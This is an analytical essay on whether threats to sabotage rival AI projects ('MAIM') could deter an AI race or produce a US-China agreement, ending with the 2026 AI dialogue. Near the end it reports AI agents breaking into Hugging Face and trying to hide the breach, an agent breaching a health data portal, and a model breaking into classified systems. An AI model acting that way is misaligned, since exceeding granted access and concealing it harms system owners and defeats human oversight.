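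Nuclear inspectors can measure physical quantities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical, only one of which a treaty had banned, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The IAEA could once state Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. No instrument gives a comparable measurement of what an AI system can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of advanced AI altogether, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that further training or added tools can extend its abilities afterwards.

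Such doubt weakens the threat even if sabotage would work. Suppose the threatening state thinks the rival's project has only a 50 per cent chance of proving decisive. In the earlier example, sabotage with a 60 per cent chance of success is then worth 30 instead of 60, so the threat is no longer credible. The state would have to be at least two-thirds sure that the project would prove decisive before sabotage was worthwhile.

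Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, that poor security at AI companies makes this easy, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert to the stakes as American ones. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it does not make the threat more believable. Their argument about espionage is stronger, and Delaney largely accepts it. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. His main doubts are about how intelligence would be interpreted. Stolen documents can show what a project is doing more easily than what it will lead to, and he thinks doubt that current methods will produce superintelligence at all is more common among influential figures in China than in America.

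Spies also have to convince politicians to take superintelligence seriously. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there will always be someone who hasn't been informed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will tend to dismiss it as science fiction. This would make a preventive war less likely, but would also make threatening one less useful.

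### How much warning there would be

If AI systems take over AI research, the time between the first clear sign of danger and a finished superintelligence may shrink. MIRI's David Abecassis thinks such an "intelligence recursion" could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage. Delaney thinks the threat of sabotage works best if the recursion happens at a moderate speed, as he expects. A very fast recursion would surprise China, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, since China could copy or steal each advance.

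Faster research could also give a government reason to act before it had proof of a threat. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that strategic forces take decades to change. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI made it possible to track such submarines, their owner could not replace them in time.

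AI that is good at hacking could help either side. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from wide release. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay in Persuasion, quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ..." A second-hand quotation is thin evidence, but if a model can get into classified networks that quickly, a similar one could presumably get into an AI company's, which would help a state watch a rival's project and damage it.

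The state with the most advanced AI would normally have the best hacking tools first, and could use them to find and repair its own weaknesses. The state that most wants to sabotage its rival would then have inferior tools. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack.

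A rival may therefore become more certain that a project is dangerous as its chance of stopping the project falls. Early on, it might have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project but be only 50 per cent sure that the project is dangerous. Later, it might be 95 per cent sure but have only a 30 per cent chance of stopping it. If a dangerous project would cause the rival a loss of 100, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 30 in the first case and 28.5 in the second. If sabotage would itself cause the rival a loss of 40, it would not be worthwhile in either case, so the threat would be credible only during some period between the two, if at all.

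### Deciding when to act

Unlike a missile launch, progress in AI is mostly gradual. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, fear "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed the intelligence recursion as a red line, which he describes as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. MIRI objects that each new model speeds up human researchers a little more, so there may be no clear point at which research becomes automatic. It also thinks the line comes too late, because little would separate permissible work, such as letting AI write software on its own, from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

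Inspections might make the line easier to monitor, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat only works if the state making it can already monitor the line. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but that would amount to blackmail, and other governments would have good reason to resist it.

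Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold even though it is undefined. Courts likewise enforce laws that use vague words like "reasonable". Governments can clarify what they will not accept as they go along, and if talking fails, they can use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

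The cases of Syria and Iran give this reply some support. Obama's red line on chemical weapons was fairly clear and still failed to deter Assad, so clarity is not enough by itself. But Iran stayed below the amount of enriched uranium that Netanyahu had marked, possibly because the limit was a quantity it could measure. The examples from Hendrycks and Khoja also involve acts that everyone would recognize. If the power went out across the United States, its government might not know whether to respond with nuclear weapons, but it would know that something had happened, whereas a government watching AI research would first have to decide whether there was anything to respond to.

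A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), openly provides for force as a last resort, on the grounds that clear incentives work better than ambiguity. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are far easier to see than a recursion, but they are also much further from superintelligence, and most of what data centres do is harmless. A threat to attack over an ordinary data centre would therefore be less credible, even though it would be easier to understand.

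### Whether sabotage would only cause delay

Developers track a model's performance closely while they train it. If someone tampers with the training, the developers may lose some work, but they can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI doubts that attacks on the hardware would be much more decisive. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, was one of the most successful operations of its kind, yet it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and has many operators, who could switch off the power once they noticed an attack.

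Abecassis has also observed tabletop exercises in which players act out the decisions of the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly but continued developing AI more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He notes that the sample is small and that the results depend on what the players and organizers assumed about sabotage.

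Physical attack has limits too. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel faced far weaker defences and far fewer known sites in Iran. Their 2025 strikes badly damaged its enrichment plants but did not eliminate its nuclear programme.

A threat of sabotage might not deter a state even if the sabotage would probably succeed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the MAIM proposal, argued that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a state that keeps going has a 40 per cent chance of finishing its programme, while a state that halts has none. To make halting the better choice, the threatener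 would have to add a punishment, such as attacks on targets other than the AI project. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably need to rely on punishments of this kind, which are more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a rival's project. Sabotage would show the rival how worried other states were. If those states tied sabotage to the riskiest methods, especially recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. Protecting a project also takes money and effort away from research. And a rival that kept fortifying its data centres after repeated warnings would reveal its intentions, so other states could consider stronger measures with more confidence. But those stronger measures are the ones a nuclear-armed rival is most likely to punish.

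Delay can also matter more than the critics acknowledge. The threat to a state's security comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so a state six months behind may need to delay its rival by only six months. Delaney therefore counts sabotage as successful if it sets American AI back by at least six months. He adds that hidden tampering, or even the claim of it, could make a government afraid to use its own AI in military systems. But delay narrows the gap only if it slows the leading side more. In Abecassis's exercises both sides slowed down, which may not have changed who was ahead.

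The condition for credibility helps to explain the pattern in those exercises. Suppose a state would lose 5 by carrying out covert sabotage that has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 100. The expected benefit is 10, so the threat is credible even though the sabotage will usually fail. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) mentions several forms of pressure short of physical attack, including interference with supply chains and campaigns that amplify local opposition to data centres. States are likely to believe threats at the bottom of the escalation ladder because the threatening state would lose little by carrying them out, but they have less reason to change course in response, since the damage would be small.

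### The risk of retaliation

A state may be able to deter sabotage of its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which stated that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile attack on a data centre would be more provocative still, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But it allows that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

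A state can make a credible threat without being willing to start a nuclear war. Schelling wrote about threats that leave something to chance, which Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, illustrates with two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to set the room alight, but each can do things that make a fire more likely. Kluth is writing about the AI race as a whole, but the idea also fits sabotage. Suppose a state would lose 1,000 units in a war, sabotage has a 2 per cent chance of causing one, and the state would lose 10 units from the sabotage's other effects. The total expected loss is 30, so sabotage that prevents an expected loss of 60 is worth the risk. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 110 and the threat is no longer credible. Nobody can estimate such risks accurately enough to know which case applies.

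Hendrycks and Khoja blame escalation on the race itself. They see a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to shift toward this view as governments grasp what is at stake, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. An escalation ladder also lets states begin with smaller acts than missile strikes. These arguments might persuade the threatening state's own citizens and allies, but the severity of retaliation depends on whether the government whose data centre has just been destroyed accepts them.

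Covert sabotage would be less dangerous, since a government cannot easily retaliate if it does not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works without attribution because the risk of sabotage alone deters states. Yet they also want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival can hardly discuss the objection with a government it cannot identify, so a state that wants its warning understood has to give up some of the protection of secrecy.

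The 2025 RAND commentary focuses less on any single act of sabotage than on the danger of spending years expecting one. In a passage quoted by Mazarr, it warns of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research for signs of danger and prone to misread them. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He says peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be tempted to strike anyway, and that inspections and agreed steps would make them less likely to do it by mistake.

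### Whether governments have adopted the idea

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly adopted such sabotage as policy. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, while most reports on Chinese views described a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. The American government has since remained committed to winning. Asked in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), cites this remark alongside his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a November 2025 executive order that compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. A government that took the threat of sabotage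 seriously might be expected to play down such ambitions.

Several American proposals of 2026 would make the threat harder to carry out. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and wants American AI infrastructure hidden, dispersed and defended. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, also relies on resilience and seeks to avoid disrupting American progress. In the earlier example, such measures lower the chance of successful sabotage from 60 to 30 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja object that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take so much time and effort that its owner would fall behind. That may deter a company, but a government that feared for its survival could decide to protect its project anyway.

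*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, examines how the United States could deter attacks on its own AI assets. It calls for commitments that rivals will believe, and for the government to coordinate with private companies because they own most of the assets. It also warns that publicly declaring data centres to be strategic assets could show an enemy how valuable and vulnerable they are.

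MIRI asks why, if MAIM already exists, states have not sabotaged one another's AI projects or threatened to, beyond restricting exports. Perhaps no project has yet looked decisive enough, which is compatible with MAIM but would make it a prediction about what states will do rather than a description of what they do now. States may also have carried out covert operations that have stayed secret. That would be compatible with MAIM too, but it would make MAIM very hard to test.

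Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these imply about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will work as proposed. He notes that the last two steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

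## Whether sabotage threats would produce or prevent an AI agreement

Delaney was estimating whether threats of sabotage would make the United States back down. An agreement would require more, because both governments would have to limit their own projects, let each other check those limits, and keep doing both after the immediate danger had passed.

How relevant the Syria and Iran cases are to an AI agreement depends on who is threatening whom. The United States and China might threaten each other's AI projects, or one or both might threaten a third country's.

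| | Syria, 2013 | Iran, 2009 to 2015 | United States and China threaten each other | Great powers threaten a third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | An attack was possible within weeks | Israeli warnings rose and fell for years | No date, because someone must first spot a dangerous project | A deadline is possible, such as the opening of a data centre |
| Way out | Give up the weapons | From 2013, limit enrichment | Both stop the riskiest research | Stop, perhaps in return for access to others' AI |
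| Assurance | Russian backing | The 2015 deal, which Washington left in 2018 | No protector, but each has nuclear weapons | Depends on whether a great power protects the target |
| Visible compliance | Mostly: chemicals left the country, though Assad kept or remade some | Largely: inspectors measured the uranium | Partly: buildings and chips are visible, abilities are not | Partly, and more easily if the country imports its chips |

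### When the United States and China threaten each other

In 2013 Russia persuaded Syria to agree to give up its chemical weapons. No other power could secure such an agreement from the United States or China. Neither needs a protector, since each can veto a Security Council resolution and answer an attack with nuclear weapons. If the United States threatened Chinese data centres, it would have to persuade the Chinese government directly.

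The timing would resemble the Iranian dispute more than the Syrian one. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will hold back superintelligence "for some years", until states can verify one another's projects. That would give governments time to negotiate, but also to build defences.

An AI agreement might be more attractive to the United States and China than Assad's deal was to him, because each would get the other's restraint. The Russians told the Syrians that they would get nothing for their sarin except not being bombed. Rehman and colleagues objected that a state loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having it sabotaged, but that applies mainly to a state that halts alone, since neither falls further behind if both halt.

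Each state would still need to know that the other had stopped its AI project. Assad could see whether the United States was keeping its promise not to attack, because breaking it would have meant missile strikes. By contrast, a state might not discover a rival's secret AI project until it had succeeded.

A joint halt would also preserve the gap between the United States and China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China might not want to stay second, and the United States might want to keep extending its lead. MIRI likewise doubts that either country is satisfied with the current balance.

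A third nuclear power could put pressure on both leading powers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Like Israel before the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, Russia would then have little of its own to limit but could frighten the leading powers into negotiating. They would still have to guess whether the agreement satisfied Russia.

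### Threats against a third country

A smaller country trying to build superintelligence would be closer to the position of Syria or Iran, with no veto and much less ability to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that nations share an interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorist groups and "small pariah states", as they once did with uranium. Washington and Beijing might therefore agree on limits for others well before they agree on limits for themselves. The great powers made this type of bargain in Resolution 1929, when they agreed to punish Iran.

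If the United States alone made the threat, China might protect the target and then press it to accept limits to prevent an attack, as Russia did with Assad. There is little evidence that China would do this. It played only a small part in disarming Syria, and it is unclear how much the Israeli warnings of 2009 and 2010 influenced it.

If both powers made the threat, they would put more pressure on the target, but nobody would be left to assure it of its safety. Assad gave up most of his sarin when the United States was threatening him and Russia was backing him. MIRI suggests studying ways to combine threats with inducements, including believable promises to share the benefits of AI. A country with little chance of building superintelligence first might value access to other countries' AI more than its own project.

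Force might not be necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply chains for the best AI hardware so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A country that has to import its chips would therefore be vulnerable to an embargo, which is easier to threaten credibly than an air strike because it is much less likely to start a war. Something similar happened in 2010, when Russia accepted United Nations sanctions on Iran partly because Congress was about to impose harsher American ones.

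### Treaties backed by force

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, called in TIME for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. He wrote that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty also keeps force as a last resort.

Under MAIM, threats come first and are supposed to lead to an agreement. Yudkowsky's threat would enforce an agreement the main powers had already made, so something else would have to persuade them to make it. The threat could still help, because a government that gives up superintelligence does not want an outsider to build it, and may be more willing to sign if it believes the members would stop the outsider.

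The proposal assumes that members can monitor AI development and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than people. It also works best against countries that cannot retaliate. If the outsider were Russia, or if China signed and then cheated, an air strike would carry the same danger of nuclear war as it would under MAIM.

An AI treaty would not by itself make it legal to bomb a country that had not signed it. Without the Security Council's approval, such an attack would still be unilateral force, no matter how many states supported it.

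Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention a version of MAIM in which several states act together. These states would share verification instead of relying on espionage alone, and would have "joint off-switches" as well as their own means of sabotage.

The value of such a switch would depend on who could use it. If any single member could shut down a suspicious project, the arrangement would resemble snapback, which Russia and China could not veto. If every member had to consent, the accused state could block the shutdown, as Russia blocked penalties against Assad in 2017. A working switch would avoid one weakness of snapback, which relies on other governments to apply penalties they may disagree with. But a state would have good reason to remove or bypass a device that let its rivals turn off its most valuable computers.

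### How threats could help

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write.

Threats of sabotage make an AI race less attractive, because a project that rivals will probably wreck is a poor investment. They could also make governments want inspections. If a rival might attack any data centre that looks dangerous, the owner of a harmless one has reason to show what it does. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

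Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will rush to set up verification without a strong reason, and describe deterrence as an "organic pathway" to cooperation. They add that inspectors could first watch for an intelligence recursion and later check limits that apply earlier in AI development, with a wider margin of safety.

MIRI objects that a state would need inspections before it could make the threat meant to secure them. This is partly right, but a state can also make threats on suspicion alone, and the target may decide that removing the suspicion is the least damaging response. Syria admitted inspectors under threat in 2013, though the United States already had good intelligence on its chemical weapons stockpile. Inspectors admitted under threat might not see everything. MIRI warns that openness obtained by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny, and Assad's incomplete declaration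 of the stockpile supports this.

The Cold War gives the argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 to limit defences that might have weakened deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings not to fortify data centres. Fujimoto and Benz describe arms control as a response to the instability created by the two countries' arms build-ups.

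However, mutual danger alone does not keep an agreement in force. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 even though each country could still destroy the other. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. They add that nuclear weapons changed over decades, while AI may have changed significantly by the time negotiators finish.

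### How threats could get in the way

A government that expects sabotage can also hide or protect its project. Iran said it built Fordow because of threats of attack, and it kept inspectors out of the bombed plants after the 2025 strikes. There is no comparable evidence from AI projects yet, but some RAND researchers already want American data centres dispersed, hidden and defended.

Inspections are hard to accept under threat because the information that shows compliance can also help an attacker. To prove that it was respecting a limit, a state might have to reveal where its largest computers are and how it powers and cools them. Hendrycks and colleagues list power and cooling systems among the things a saboteur could disrupt. They also suggest that states prepare to sabotage a rival by gathering information on the work of its AI scientists, whom inspectors would probably meet.

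As a remedy, they propose letting an AI system do the inspecting. It would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a forbidden kind of model. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. It could keep trade secrets and military work from foreign inspectors, but both governments would have to trust the system. They would also still have to declare the buildings it inspected, so a country that had hidden a data centre to protect it from missiles would first have to reveal where it was.

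Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think AI safety talks would give Washington insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a reason for the United States to join the talks and for China to say little in them, particularly if China thinks the United States might one day sabotage its projects.

Threats may also make restraint seem less worthwhile. A government that stops under pressure has to trust that its rival will stop too and will not attack anyway. Iran was attacked twice during negotiations, which gives other governments little reason for such trust. To be ready to carry out sabotage, each country's hackers would probably need access to the other's AI companies. If one side discovered them, it could not easily tell whether they were there to watch for cheating or to prepare an attack.

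MIRI notes that a state may let its private firms continue towards superintelligence, rather than take control of them, because it fears that interfering would ruin its chance of winning. Threats from abroad could strengthen that fear.

### An example with both effects

Suppose an agreement costs each side 10 + 100q. The 10 is what it gives up by limiting its own AI, q is the chance that its rival cheats without being detected, and 100 is what it would lose in that case. If having no agreement costs 20, a government will sign only when

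10 + 100q < 20, so q < 0.1

If threats of sabotage raise a state's loss from having no agreement to 40, it will sign whenever q is below 0.3, so it will accept a less reliable agreement than it would have without the threats. But if the threats also lead each side to hide its projects and q rises to 0.35, the loss under the agreement is 45 and both sides refuse to sign.

| Situation | Chance of undetected cheating | Cost of agreement | Cost of no agreement | Result |
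|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats, cheating easy to detect | 0.08 | 18 | 20 | Agreement |
| No threats, cheating harder to detect | 0.20 | 30 | 20 | No agreement |
| Threats, no extra concealment | 0.20 | 30 | 40 | Agreement |
| Threats, much more concealment | 0.35 | 45 | 40 | No agreement |

When threats fail in this way, each side loses 40 instead of the 20 it would have lost without them. If q started at 0.08, the threats also prevented an agreement that both sides would have signed.

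If threats make having no agreement worse by 20, that offsets an increase of 0.2 in q. Threats make agreement more likely if concealment raises q by less than 0.2, and less likely if it raises q by more. They might also lower q, because a party that expects to lose its project if caught cheating has less reason to cheat.

Inspections could make both sides willing to sign. Suppose they add 5 to each side's losses under the agreement but bring q back down from 0.35 to 0.2. Each side then loses 35 by signing and 40 by refusing, so both sign. But if the inspections also help a future attacker by revealing targets, and this raises the added loss from 5 to 12, each side loses 42 by signing and both refuse. The outcome therefore depends on how well inspectors can detect cheating without finding targets.

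So far the example has treated the two sides alike. Suppose one government expected to wreck its rival's projects while protecting its own, and therefore put the cost of having no agreement at only 5. It would refuse even a perfectly verified agreement, which costs 10. The same problem arises in Voeten's model if both sides can act alone and each expects to get its way. Threats of sabotage are more likely to help produce an agreement when both governments expect to lose from carrying them out. They might expect this while both depend on large, vulnerable data centres, but that may change if the leader in AI also has much better tools for attack and defence.

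These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure q. They also leave out the chance that someone carries out the threat and starts a war, which would count against using threats even where they make an agreement more likely.

The largest AI projects are probably too big to hide completely at first. But a government with several years' warning could spread its computers over more sites, and researchers may eventually need fewer computers in one place. Threats are therefore more likely to backfire the longer they continue without producing an agreement.

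### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China resumed talks about AI risks in 2026 without either publicly threatening to sabotage the other's projects. According to Chow, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks when Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May.

The first round of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

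On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced both a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese text has "AI" where the American one has "SI". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over AI far beyond human ability.

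The White House did not say who would run the incident channel, how it would work or which incidents would count, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information.

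On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next round was due on 27 November.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither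 government had explained how the understanding would work.

These commitments are modest compared with the agreements on Syria and Iran. They do not limit AI development, provide for inspections or forbid attacks on data centres. They are closer to what Fujimoto and Benz call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control but not for measures like these. McGuire told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

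### What brought the two governments together

The officials involved have not cited threats of sabotage in describing their concerns. Before the September summit, Bessent named uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks under discussion, according to Arab48. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The specialists VOA interviewed about the incident channel also discussed accidents and attacks that use AI, not threats to destroy a rival's projects.

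Their silence does not rule out a role for such threats. Governments rarely discuss covert sabotage in public, and Chinese or American officials may privately fear it. But nobody has claimed credit for such a threat here, and states that make successful threats usually want the credit, as the United States did over Syria and Netanyahu did over Iran.

AI incidents explain the channel better than sabotage threats do. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo thought a likely reason to use the channel would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, gave the example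 of an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

These incidents cannot explain why the talks resumed, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold them. Worry about AI hacking also predated the July attack, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos in April. Better relations between the two governments probably also helped restart the talks. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, and the leaders' meetings in May and September also produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a longer trade truce, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There is no sign that either side traded a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but it was easier to add AI to a negotiation already under way.

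The terms of the dialogue also suggest that the threat of sabotage did not prompt it. Governments that feared attacks on their AI projects would probably ask for a promise not to attack data centres, or for rules on which research was too dangerous. Neither government mentioned such a request in its announcement of the dialogue.

The channel might still help if sabotage became a serious danger. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished between accidents in AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government whose systems suddenly failed might not know whether the cause was an accident or an attack, and could use the channel to ask before retaliating. MAIM's supporters want this kind of communication, although the fear of sabotage does not seem to have led to the channel's creation.

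Fear of losing control of AI could help an agreement in a way that threats cannot, because it increases the loss each side expects without an agreement but gives neither a new reason to hide its computers from the other's missiles. If it raised that loss from 20 to 40 in the earlier example and left q at 0.2, both governments would sign. It might also make inspections more welcome, since a government that fears an accident in its rival's laboratory has reason to share safety methods as well as demand information.

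This concern has spread to people who once put more emphasis on deterrence. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote MAIM and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. VOA reported that the essay calls on AI researchers to leave their "default path". Its report does not mention threats between states.

The American government has not drawn the same conclusion. In Shenzhen Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it needed watching. He has also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the summit, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese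 models. The United States can share testing methods and report accidents without giving up any of that lead.
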